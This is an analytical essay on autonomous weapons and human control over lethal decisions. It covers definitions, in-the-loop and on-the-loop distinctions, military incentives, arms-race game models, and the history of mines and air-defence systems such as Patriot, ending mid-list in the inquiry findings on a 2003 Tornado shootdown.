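# Strategic pressure toward autonomous weapons, and the case for keeping the decision to kill with a human

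## What does it mean for a weapon to initiate lethal force?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The category includes landmines as well as drones whose software picks vehicles out of a camera image. Armed forces want such weapons because they act quickly, can be used in large numbers, and are hard to jam when they need no radio link. Critics, including the ethicist Wendell Wallach, argue that a person should always make the decision to kill. Governments have debated these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, the Turkish news channel Anews reported, they gave a group of experts two more years to draft rules and left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

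To initiate lethal force is to make the choice that starts a particular attack on a person, or on a target that may contain people. This definition is hard to apply because an attack is a series of steps, which people and machines can divide between them in many ways.

### The steps of an attack

American officers abbreviate the kill chain as F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) recommend asking whether a machine performs each step, because different steps raise different worries. They are much less troubled by a machine tracking something a soldier has already identified than by a machine finding the target itself.

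To work out who or what initiates lethal force, it helps to divide an attack into steps. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it (as a truck, a radar or a man with a rifle, for example), select it as the target, approve the attack, and fire. There may also be a chance to abort before the munition lands.

| Weapon | What selects the target | What a human approves | What sets it off | Can a human still abort? |
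|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The operator, from the camera picture | This attack, now | The operator's command | Yes, until the shot |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | The crew, before launch | This attack, just before launch | The crew's launch; the seeker then steers | Often not after launch |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | The munition, from signals it picks up | A type of target and a search area | A match with a stored radar signal | On some models |
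| Sentry gun | A guard or the software, depending on the mode | Each shot, or only the automatic mode | A guard's command or the software | Yes, if a guard is watching |
| Landmine | The fuse | The laying of the mine, perhaps years earlier | Weight on the plate | No |

The homing missile may fly its last stretch without any link to the crew, but the crew has already picked its target. Software that steers a drone or missile onto its target like this provides *terminal guidance*. With the radar-hunting munition, the crew picks only a type of target. The munition circles over an area until it detects a signal that matches one in its library, and then it dives. Nobody knows at launch which radar it will hit, when it will hit, or who will be nearby.

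Whether a sentry gun initiates lethal force depends on a setting that an outsider cannot see. Its sensors flag a person who crosses a line, and then either a guard or the software fires. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) noted in *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that South Korea and Israel had already deployed robotic sentries capable of carrying weapons.

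### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. A human is *out of the loop* if nobody can step in after activation. The expression "on the loop" first appeared in a US Air Force plan for 2009 to 2047, according to Wendell Wallach's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017).

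If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted, a weapon with an operator "in the loop" holds its attack, while one with a supervisor "on the loop" goes ahead. The supervised weapon also goes ahead if the enemy has jammed the supervisor's radio link.

Military doctrine now draws this distinction. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters read. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays their account that the revision looks ahead from present systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for all critical operational decisions.

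Outsiders often cannot check whether a weapon fires on its own or waits for a human's approval. UNIDIR found that even for a widely deployed gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, some observers reported automatic firing while others insisted that a human approved every engagement.

### How the Pentagon and the Red Cross define the weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's internal directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons supervised by a human on the loop.

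The directive contrasts this with the *semi-autonomous* weapon, which is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. This distinction classifies most of the entries in the table above. The homing missile is semi-autonomous because the crew chose its target, and the radar hunter is autonomous because the crew chose only a class of targets.

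For "fire and forget" missiles, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends on tactics and procedures. The crew must launch the missile so that, when its seeker switches on, the chosen targets are probably the only ones within its reach. If the crew fires the same missile into a crowded area, the seeker may well select something nobody chose. Perhaps this is why labels conflict. UNIDIR noted that in 2003 the Royal Air Force described its Brimstone anti-tank missile as "fully autonomous", although the American directive classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow such procedures.

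The Pentagon's directive also excludes several kinds of weapon, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, and cyber weapons. Mines are excluded even though they fit the wording of the definition well enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, puts more weight on what the user does not know. It defines autonomous weapons as systems that can choose their targets and use force against them without human intervention, according to the news site Arab48's *128 دولة تتوافق على خطوة لتنظيم الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026). After the user activates the weapon, sensors and software compare what they detect with a stored description of a target. The user may know what type of target the weapon is looking for without knowing whom it will hit or when, according to the ICRC's account in Al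 Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*.

Lundgren and Wood are largely right to treat the two definitions as a single "standard view". Both are based on selecting and engaging targets. Neither requires AI or the capacity to learn, and neither is limited to weapons that kill. Both leave out whether the target is a person or a thing, how large an area the weapon searches and for how long, and how reliable it is. The ICRC (2026) addresses the first omission in its legal proposals, which call on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly, a much smaller class than its definition covers.

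Lundgren and Wood complain that such a broad definition lumps together weapons with little in common. But narrower definitions have done worse. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so it could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since loosened the wording. The CCW's expert group chose a broad definition. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. In July 2026 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still complained that no one could agree on what the term means.

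### Movement, target selection and artificial intelligence

Discussions of "killer robots" often conflate a machine's ability to move by itself, its ability to select targets, and its use of artificial intelligence. To separate these, UNIDIR proposed asking which of a weapon's functions are autonomous. A drone that flies itself to an area and waits for orders navigates on its own but does not select targets. A program that flags vehicles in satellite images may use the most advanced AI available, but a human is still in the loop if an officer approves each strike. A buried landmine cannot move and contains no AI, but it selects its target by exploding under whoever steps on it.

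Not everyone would say that a mine selects its target. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) found that people's sense of a weapon's autonomy depends on how specifically a human has designated the target in time, place and description, and on how much freedom the machine has in carrying out the order. A mine can do only one thing, so it strikes most people as less autonomous than a robotic tank with orders to guard a perimeter.

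No person picks the particular victim of a mine or an autonomous tank, so the two belong together on the question of who initiates an attack. A machine "selects" a target when something its sensor registers matches a description that someone stored in advance. A pressure plate uses a single number for this, and a neural network uses a very large set of them. The network may be far better at telling a soldier from a child, but its errors may be far harder to predict or explain.

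### Four rules from the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, already applies to these weapons. It imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and the December 2025 draft says explicitly that these duties do not fall on machines.

- *Distinction*: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Combatants who surrender also gain protection, and, as the ICRC points out, that can happen within seconds.
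- *Proportionality*: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions*: attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians. That includes checking the target beforehand and calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.
- *Military necessity*: a force may use only the violence that a legitimate military purpose requires, and necessity does not excuse breaking the other rules.

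### The robot and the hospital

Wallach describes a case that is hard to classify with any of these terms. Soldiers load explosives onto a BigDog, a four-legged walking robot made by Boston Dynamics, and send it by satellite navigation to an enemy outpost, where it is programmed to detonate them. While the robot is walking, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians, and the robot explodes when it arrives.

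Looking at each step helps show who initiated the killing. A human found the outpost, identified it, selected it and approved the attack, all before the robot left. The program only moved the robot and triggered the weapon. Nobody could abort the attack, or at least nobody was watching. Under the Pentagon's definition, this is arguably not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the individual target. Wallach nevertheless calls it a "dumb" lethal autonomous weapon, and thinks people may have as much reason to fear such machines as clever ones.

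If an order given in advance counts as the decision to kill, the commander initiated the killing and the explosion carried out that decision. The remaining legal question is whether the commander took enough care, which depends on whether the intelligence was good and whether it was reasonable to assume that the site would stay as it was.

If instead the decision has to concern the attack that actually takes place, it is hard to find anyone who made it. The commander decided to destroy an outpost, but the outpost was gone by the time of the explosion. Saying that the robot decided doesn't help much, because it compared two sets of coordinates, and Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only ever "execute processes". The duty to call off an attack doesn't apply either, because the change at the site never became apparent to anyone.

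Wallach would require *real-time authorization*, meaning human approval of a specific attack when it is made, whenever the target is a combatant or a place that might hold both combatants and civilians. Neither an advance kill order nor a supervisor on the loop would meet this requirement. In the example, someone would have to inspect the site just before the charge could go off.

As Wallach concedes, a cruise missile fails the same test. Commanders have little or no ability to change its effect after launch. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a missile fired at a supposed terrorist base where people come and go. Nobody designated the individuals who happen to be inside when it lands. If the robot is ruled out because circumstances may change between the order and the explosion, so are many weapons that armies have used for decades without anyone calling them autonomous.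 A missile is in the air for a much shorter time than a robot is on the road, but relying on that difference would make the rule a matter of degree, and somebody would have to decide how long a delay to allow.

The December 2025 draft takes that approach, asking for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The means it lists include advance limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A commander might meet this standard by sending the robot on a ten-minute walk to a recently observed site, but probably not by sending it on a two-day march. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that such wording should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

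Both camps can claim the phrase *meaningful human control*, the contested standard for how much a person must know and decide for an attack to count as theirs. Wallach found definitions ranging from a commander's advance order to a human taking part in selecting and killing each target, so two governments can endorse the phrase and still disagree about whether anyone controlled the robot.

### What "expendable" means

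The robot in the example is also an *expendable system*, meaning an uncrewed machine whose loss means losing money and capability but no lives. Military writers call machines "attritable" if they are cheap enough to lose in large numbers, but many uncrewed machines are too expensive for that. In December 1999, a Global Hawk, an uncrewed aircraft, ran off a runway and its nose collapsed. Wallach puts the damage at $5.3 million, but there was no crew on board to hurt.

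Expendability and autonomy are separate properties. A cheap drone can be expendable even if a pilot with a headset approves every attack it makes. "Expendable" also describes only what the attacker stands to lose. Wallach counts sparing one's own soldiers as the most obvious moral good these weapons offer, but a patient in a makeshift hospital is in no less danger because the machine outside has no crew.

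## Why does the search for advantage favour autonomy?

Armed forces usually want a machine to choose targets as a way to achieve some other aim. They want to shoot down a missile in time, keep a drone useful when its radio fails, send out more drones than they have operators, or keep their own soldiers away from enemy fire. These aims create pressure to automate different steps of an attack. Software that does not both select and attack a target would often meet them.

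### Reaction time

Fast weapons leave little time for a person to approve each shot. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on missiles "screaming in at you at Mach 6". A missile at that speed travels about two kilometres a second, so it comes about twenty kilometres closer if an officer takes ten seconds to approve a shot. Leys's main example is the Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles. Waiting for approval could mean losing the ship, so the crew can set the gun to find and engage incoming missiles by itself.

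Putting a human on the loop doesn't solve the problem, because a veto is little use if the engagement ends before anyone has understood it. Leys expects such a supervisor to become irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst. But the crew can still limit the weapon by deciding when to switch the automatic mode on and what it may shoot at. Anderson and Waxman (2012) note in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* that Aegis, the US Navy's larger air-defence system, has four levels of human control and acts without human intervention in its fully automatic "casualty" mode.

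Most targets, unlike missiles, leave time for a human to decide. A fuel depot will still be there in ten minutes, so a drone gains no speed advantage by bombing it without human approval. In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction time, such as cyber and electronic warfare (quoted in Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*).

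Anderson and Waxman describe how the speed argument could spread from defence to attack. In air combat, the pilot who observes, orients, decides and acts faster than the opponent has the advantage. The American strategist John Boyd called this cycle the OODA loop. An uncrewed fighter could make turns that no pilot would survive, and it might have to fire faster than a human could. Fighters also attack targets on the ground, so the automation could carry over to attacks that do not require such speed. This is plausible but not inevitable, because an air force could turn off the dogfighting automation for ground attacks.

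### Radio links

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link for every step a human performs. The enemy can jam the link, capture it or use it to locate the drone. Sauer adds that even a working link delays every command a little. If the link fails, the drone either finishes the attack on its own or aborts it.

How much a drone must do on its own depends on when it loses its link to the operator. If the operator has already picked out a truck, the drone needs only terminal guidance to attack it. If the link fails before anyone has found a target, the drone can attack only if it finds, identifies and selects one itself.

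Several lesser remedies keep the approval with a person. Stealthy surveillance drones such as the American RQ-170 receive their commands in short bursts that start pre-set routines, and Anderson and Waxman note that short signals are harder to detect or disrupt. Leys cites a 2014 RAND study which found that a drone needs fewer messages if it plans its route on board. A drone can also turn back when it loses contact. With all these remedies, the drone will miss targets that appear while it is out of contact.

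Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, mentions a more permissive arrangement, in which drones have orders to fire at their own discretion if they lose contact with their controllers. The enemy can cause that loss of contact by jamming, so in effect it decides when human approval ends, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the approval matters.

Armed forces also have a reason to cut the radio link to a weapon deliberately, since nobody can hack a weapon over a radio it doesn't use. Anderson and Waxman predicted that they would cut links for this reason. But the commander then can't redirect the weapon or call it off.

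Under water, a weapon often has no usable communications link to its operator. The American Mk 60 CAPTOR, an encapsulated torpedo, waits below the surface until it picks up the sonar signature of an enemy ship. A less autonomous weapon could not do that job. The need for autonomy is less settled in the air. According to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees AI on drones as part of a race between Ukraine and Russia over radio communications.

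### More machines than operators

Large fleets make it harder to identify, select and approve targets, all at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 drones search an area and each finds a possible target every five minutes. That makes 120 decisions a minute. Five operators would have to make 24 each, which leaves 2.5 seconds per decision.

These operators are still in the loop, but 2.5 seconds is hardly enough time to tell whether a man with a tube on his shoulder is carrying a mortar or a drainpipe. Sauer argues that people need time to evaluate a decision for their role to remain relevant, and he contrasts meaningful control with mindlessly pressing a button as a machine feeds in information. The 2.5 seconds is also an average, and operators will sometimes have less, because drones that fly together tend to find possible targets at the same time.

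On the same figures, allowing 30 seconds for each decision would take 60 operators, one for every ten drones. Alternatively, software could discard nine in ten candidates, such as burnt-out wrecks and vehicles that another drone has already reported. That would leave 12 decisions a minute and give the original five operators 25 seconds for each. The software would do much of the identifying, and when it wrongly discarded something, the drones would miss a target. A person would still look at everything the drones attacked.

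If each of the 600 drones can attack only once, approving every candidate target would use up the fleet in five minutes. If the attacks are spread over an hour, there are ten a minute, which gives each of five operators 30 seconds per attack. So a large fleet doesn't by itself force a commander to give up human approval, provided that software sorts the candidates and the commander can wait.

Sometimes the commander can't wait. To overwhelm an air defence before its crews reload, all 600 drones may have to strike within five minutes, which again leaves the operators 2.5 seconds per attack. Even then, people can approve fixed targets such as bridges or known radar sites one by one before take-off, so only a massed attack on moving targets really calls for machine selection.

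Leys warns that large drone fleets may overwhelm the radio channels as well as the operators, which is a reason to put the sorting software on the drones themselves. Once the software is there, letting it choose the target takes little additional engineering.

### Soldiers' lives

The wish to spare soldiers is not a reason to automate any particular step of an attack, because a remote operator can stay out of the cockpit or the trench and still approve every shot. In Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS gives the example of a drone that defends a front-line position so that a service member doesn't have to. Klare reports that the US Army similarly wants robots to replace soldiers on foot and crewed vehicles in the most exposed fighting. Remote control would serve both purposes as long as the link held and there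 were enough operators.

Anderson and Waxman count political pressure to protect one's own personnel among the main causes of lethal autonomy. They are right if they mean that this pressure leads militaries to use more uncrewed machines, whose control links can be jammed and which can become too numerous for people to control. But protecting personnel is a weak direct argument for letting a machine approve attacks.

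Heather Roff, who briefed CCW delegates on the military rationale in April 2015, looks back over three decades of American research on military AI in Duck of Minerva's *The New Mineshaft Gap* (2015). She argues that the main motive is winning, with protecting one's own forces secondary and protecting civilians playing little part, if any.

### Cheap machines and the American programmes

Cheap, expendable machines make the shortage of operators worse. In December 2025 the US Army announced a $1 billion initiative to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). That is roughly $2,900 a drone. At this price the trained operator soon becomes the expensive part of the system. A commander can also risk sending such a drone beyond radio range, because losing it hardly matters.

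The software need not add much to the price. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's military is deploying specialised models that run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models.

Cheap weapons also make expensive ones look like a bad investment. Jensen describes Iran using $100,000 drones to destroy radars worth millions. The United States lost dozens of MQ-9 Reapers, large remotely piloted aircraft, in its campaign against Iran, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) describes plans to field a cheaper successor in large numbers and much sooner. At sea, Klare found naval analysts who thought the price of one modern destroyer might buy hundreds of robotic vessels. Losing a dozen of those would matter less to the outcome of a battle than losing the destroyer. Each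 such trade replaces a few machines that have plenty of operators with many that have fewer operators each.

The Pentagon's pursuit of autonomy includes the Replicator initiative, which began in 2023 with the aim of fielding thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. Albon (2024) reported in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* that Congress gave it $200 million in March 2024, far less than Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had predicted. Robertson (2025) wrote in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* that its prospects were in doubt by January 2025, and that the ability to compete with China was at stake.

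The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has since absorbed Replicator. It received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for 2027, more than 200 times as much. Some of that increase is probably bookkeeping, because the request combines all of the department's uncrewed programmes. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems within the year and millions later. He also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by 1 October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

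Congress has not approved most of this money. The administration sought it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. (Military Times treats the roughly $50 billion that Hegseth mentioned in October as separate from the $53.6 billion, but MeriTalk's reports place both in the reconciliation request, so they may well be mostly the same money.) MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill offers $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Defense Daily reports that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence subcommittee, has said Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation.

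Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the department would consider giving up some of its costlier conventional weapons to pay for cheap drones if the money doesn't come (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*). Armed forces seldom offer to give up weapons, so his statement is better evidence of intent than a large request to Congress, although the Pentagon hasn't given any up yet.

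Deliveries are much smaller than the plans. During 2026 the Pentagon sent its Middle East command more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

These programmes are good evidence that the Pentagon wants large numbers of cheap machines, but much weaker evidence that it wants those machines to attack without an operator's approval. Of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion would pay for defences against them, and $4.5 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy", which lets machines coordinate with one another. A drone that the Pentagon counts under "autonomous warfare" may still need an operator's approval before every attack.

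### Rivalry as a two-player game

A government might accept all the lesser remedies and still worry that its rival won't. Christopher Korpela and Michael Saxon, of West Point's Robotics Research Center, imagine a machine that waits for human approval fighting one that doesn't. The first can't keep up, so the second destroys it and then kills the people behind it. They admit this is an assumption, but think it a good one.

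Game theory makes the worry more precise. Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint (keeping a human in the loop) and arming (building weapons that need no human approval). The invented numbers below show how much one state values each outcome. The rival's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 1 |
| **State arms** | 4 | 2 |

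A state gets 4 from arming and 3 from restraint if its rival holds back, and 2 from arming and 1 from restraint if its rival arms. Arming is better in both cases, so both states arm and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by arming.

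The reasoning depends on the 4, which represents the belief that superiority is worth more than mutual restraint. Roff compares this belief to a scene in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which American leaders facing nuclear annihilation worry that the Soviets will have more mineshafts to shelter in. At the 2015 talks, some governments wanted to wait until the technology had matured before discussing limits, which Roff took to mean that those who had it wanted to stay ahead.

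In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach grants that the weapons have short-term benefits but argues that the long-term consequences of a robot arms race could far outweigh them. In the table's terms, each state tries to get the 4 and both end up with the 2.

American officials have worried more openly about the payoff of 1, which a country receives when it alone shows restraint. Work said in 2016 that the United States might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Two years later the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Klare, said it was possible, if not likely, that the US military "could feel compelled" to develop fully autonomous weapons in response to an enemy's.

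### If arming alone does not pay

Commanders have reasons to doubt that superiority in these weapons would be worth a 4. They value control and predictability, and a weapon that attacks the wrong thing at machine speed may well attack their own troops. Sauer thinks this risk gives armed forces an incentive to keep humans in the decision as a fail-safe. Leys cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in friendly-fire incidents during the Iraq War after crews had learned to trust its software. Image recognition can also fail in odd ways, as in an experiment cited by Klare in which a classifier repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle.

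More testing would help, but only up to a point. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon, so a militarily valuable weapon will be somewhat unpredictable. Rivals also keep replacing their systems, so what one side learns from an encounter between two old systems may not apply to the new ones.

Suppose that arming alone brings only 2.5 because the weapons are unreliable, and that the other payoffs are unchanged. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself.

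- Restraint brings 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average.
- Arming brings 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* on average.

Restraint is the better choice when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, that is, when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back expects 2.6 from restraint and 2.4 from arming. At 50 per cent, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.25 from arming, so it arms.

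This game is a stag hunt, which has two stable outcomes. If both states show restraint, neither gains by arming alone, and if both arm, neither gains by disarming alone. Which outcome they reach depends on whether they trust each other, which made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

How much trust a state needs depends on how bad the weapons are. If arming alone has a payoff of *x*, restraint is better when the state's level of trust, *p*, exceeds 1/(4 − *x*). This threshold is 50 per cent when *x* is 2 and about 91 per cent when *x* is 2.9. Once *x* reaches 3, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

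It is a little odd to assume that the weapons are unreliable for a state that arms alone but work as well as before when both sides have them. If mutual arming brings 1.5 instead of 2, and arming alone still brings 2.5, the two-thirds threshold falls to one-half. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so we can't use the game to predict what states will do, but it does show that a modest disagreement about reliability can make a hopeless case for restraint reasonable.

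The strongest evidence would be the behaviour of a state that was confident its rival would show restraint. It would arm anyway if the two were in a prisoner's dilemma, but hold back if they were in a stag hunt. An army could also run an exercise under jamming between two forces that are identical except that only one requires human approval, and subtract friendly fire and wasted munitions from each side's successes. Where weapons already have an automatic mode, researchers could check crews' records to see how often they switch it on when their orders allow it.

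Spending is weak evidence of which game states are playing, because a state that distrusts its rival will arm in either one. The American drone budgets therefore can't settle the question, however large they get. Work's statement can't settle it either, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also want to advertise its restraint.

Korpela and Saxon recommend a middle course that is not in the table. They argue that a country should remove humans from the loop only when it faces annihilation by a regime that violates rights and uses autonomous weapons itself. To be ready for that, the country must develop the weapons, train with them and experiment with ways of using them.

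But these preparations look like arming, and a rival can hardly check whether the country means to hold back, because the final difference may be a software setting. Suppose the preparations lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the country will hold back from 80 to 60 per cent. In the stag hunt, the rival then expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.3 from arming, so it arms, and the preparations help cause the emergency they were meant for.

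### Small steps

Both games treat arming as a single decision, but Anderson and Waxman argued in 2012 that lethal autonomous machines would "inevitably enter the future battlefield" one small step at a time. Better sensors and computers would make the machines possible, while the increasing pace of operations and the wish to protect people would create demand for them.

A small armed robot that peacekeepers use to scout a city where snipers are active illustrates the steps toward autonomy. At first the robot looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. Then the army notices that an enemy could jam or hack the link to the operator, and it cuts the link to protect the robot. An officer who would have refused to field the final version at the outset might well approve each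 of these changes.

The prediction has described planners' intentions fairly well. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman knew of no plans to remove humans from the decision to fire a drone's weapons. By 2017 a US Army strategy quoted by Klare set out a progression from tethered robots through remote control and semi-autonomous functions to "fully autonomous systems". The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 also suggests a move toward autonomy. But these are all plans, and in late 2026 Bondar judged that drones able to operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of their promise.

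Anderson and Waxman argue that the move toward autonomous weapons is incremental and inevitable, but they support the second, stronger claim less well. Better software also improves terminal guidance and the sorting of candidate targets, which makes it easier to leave approval with a person. Steps toward autonomy can also be reversed, since an Aegis crew that turns on the automatic mode can turn it off. In the Hoover Institution version of their essay, Anderson and Waxman concede that bans on new weapons have had mixed results. Prohibitions on submarines and aircraft eroded, while the ban on poison gas remained considerably effective through the twentieth century.

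The same essay predicts that rivals will mostly race to find ways to counter autonomous weapons. The American deliveries to the Middle East fit this prediction rather well, since more than nine in ten of the items were counter-drone systems, although the item count doesn't show how the money was divided.

Moving in small steps also gives commanders who value control several chances to refuse. In the peacekeeping example, the most important step to refuse is probably the move from requiring an operator's approval to giving the operator only a veto, after which an attack goes ahead even if the operator is distracted.

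## Have militaries given up human control when it paid?

Armed forces could give up human control for military advantage long before anyone called a weapon autonomous. If they usually make that choice, the record before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 should show that they delegated the decision to attack whenever it helped and seldom took it back.

### Mines and torpedoes

A navy that lays mines gives up control over which ships they sink, but it can close a strait without keeping ships there. Mines that broke loose during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking neutral merchant ships after the war ended. In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague agreed that unanchored contact mines had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them, and anchored mines as soon as they broke loose. They also banned laying mines off an enemy's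 coast for the sole purpose of stopping merchant ships.

The one-hour rule set a time limit on a weapon that nobody controls, similar to the limit suggested for autonomous weapons in the CCW's December 2025 draft. The rule on merchant shipping was easy to evade because a navy could nearly always claim a second purpose. Both sides mined the North Sea heavily in the First World War. Governments had regulated some side effects of mines but still allowed them to kill without a human decision.

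Sea mines are still legal, and some of them do more than wait. According to Scharre, in *Army of None*, the American CAPTOR could send its torpedo after a ship up to 8,000 yards away, while a ship has to pass over an ordinary mine to set it off. The United States has retired the CAPTOR, but Russia and China still had a similar weapon when Scharre wrote. (Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.)

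Homing torpedoes involve much less delegation. In the Second World War, German submarines fired a torpedo called the Wren, which steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The crew still chose what to attack, so this was an early form of terminal guidance. The torpedo could home in on the submarine that had fired it, so crews learned to dive straight after launch. Scharre points out that they would have controlled the Wren if they could, but had no way to. Engineers later built munitions that an operator can steer through a trailing wire, though only over short distances. The lack of human control over a weapon is therefore not always evidence that somebody chose to give it up.

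### Automatic defences on ships and bases

The evidence that militaries have traded control for advantage is much stronger in air defence. Scharre counts at least thirty countries with weapons that can defend ships, bases or vehicles without approval for each shot. These weapons help crews survive attacks by guided missiles, which mostly hit their targets and which an enemy can fire many at a time. When shells and bombs were unguided, a crew could ride out a barrage and expect most of it to miss.

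Accidents haven't led navies to give these weapons up. In February 1991 the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at decoy foil from the battleship USS *Missouri* and hit the battleship. In the worst disaster involving Aegis, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The captain of the *Vincennes* authorised the shot himself, so the disaster is weak evidence of what happens when people delegate that decision, although *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, includes it among its cases.

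### Patriot

The history of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system is much better documented, largely thanks to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on it for more than 35 years. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it can't fire until an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to an older system, Safeguard, which was designed to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded it in January 1984, official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

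Patriot crews began to use the automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for a person to handle step by step. Anecdotally, there were near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot didn't shoot any down. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the system after the war. He warned about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to give its crews less training and staff them with less experienced soldiers.

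In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot system worked as intended against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It rated eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the ballistic missiles caused no coalition deaths. But Patriot also destroyed two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members.

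The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found a long chain of failures:

- Patriot's computer classed the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, when they could have been limited to those Iraq was likely to have.
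- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, didn't answer. The likeliest cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.
- The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through another battery's radio.
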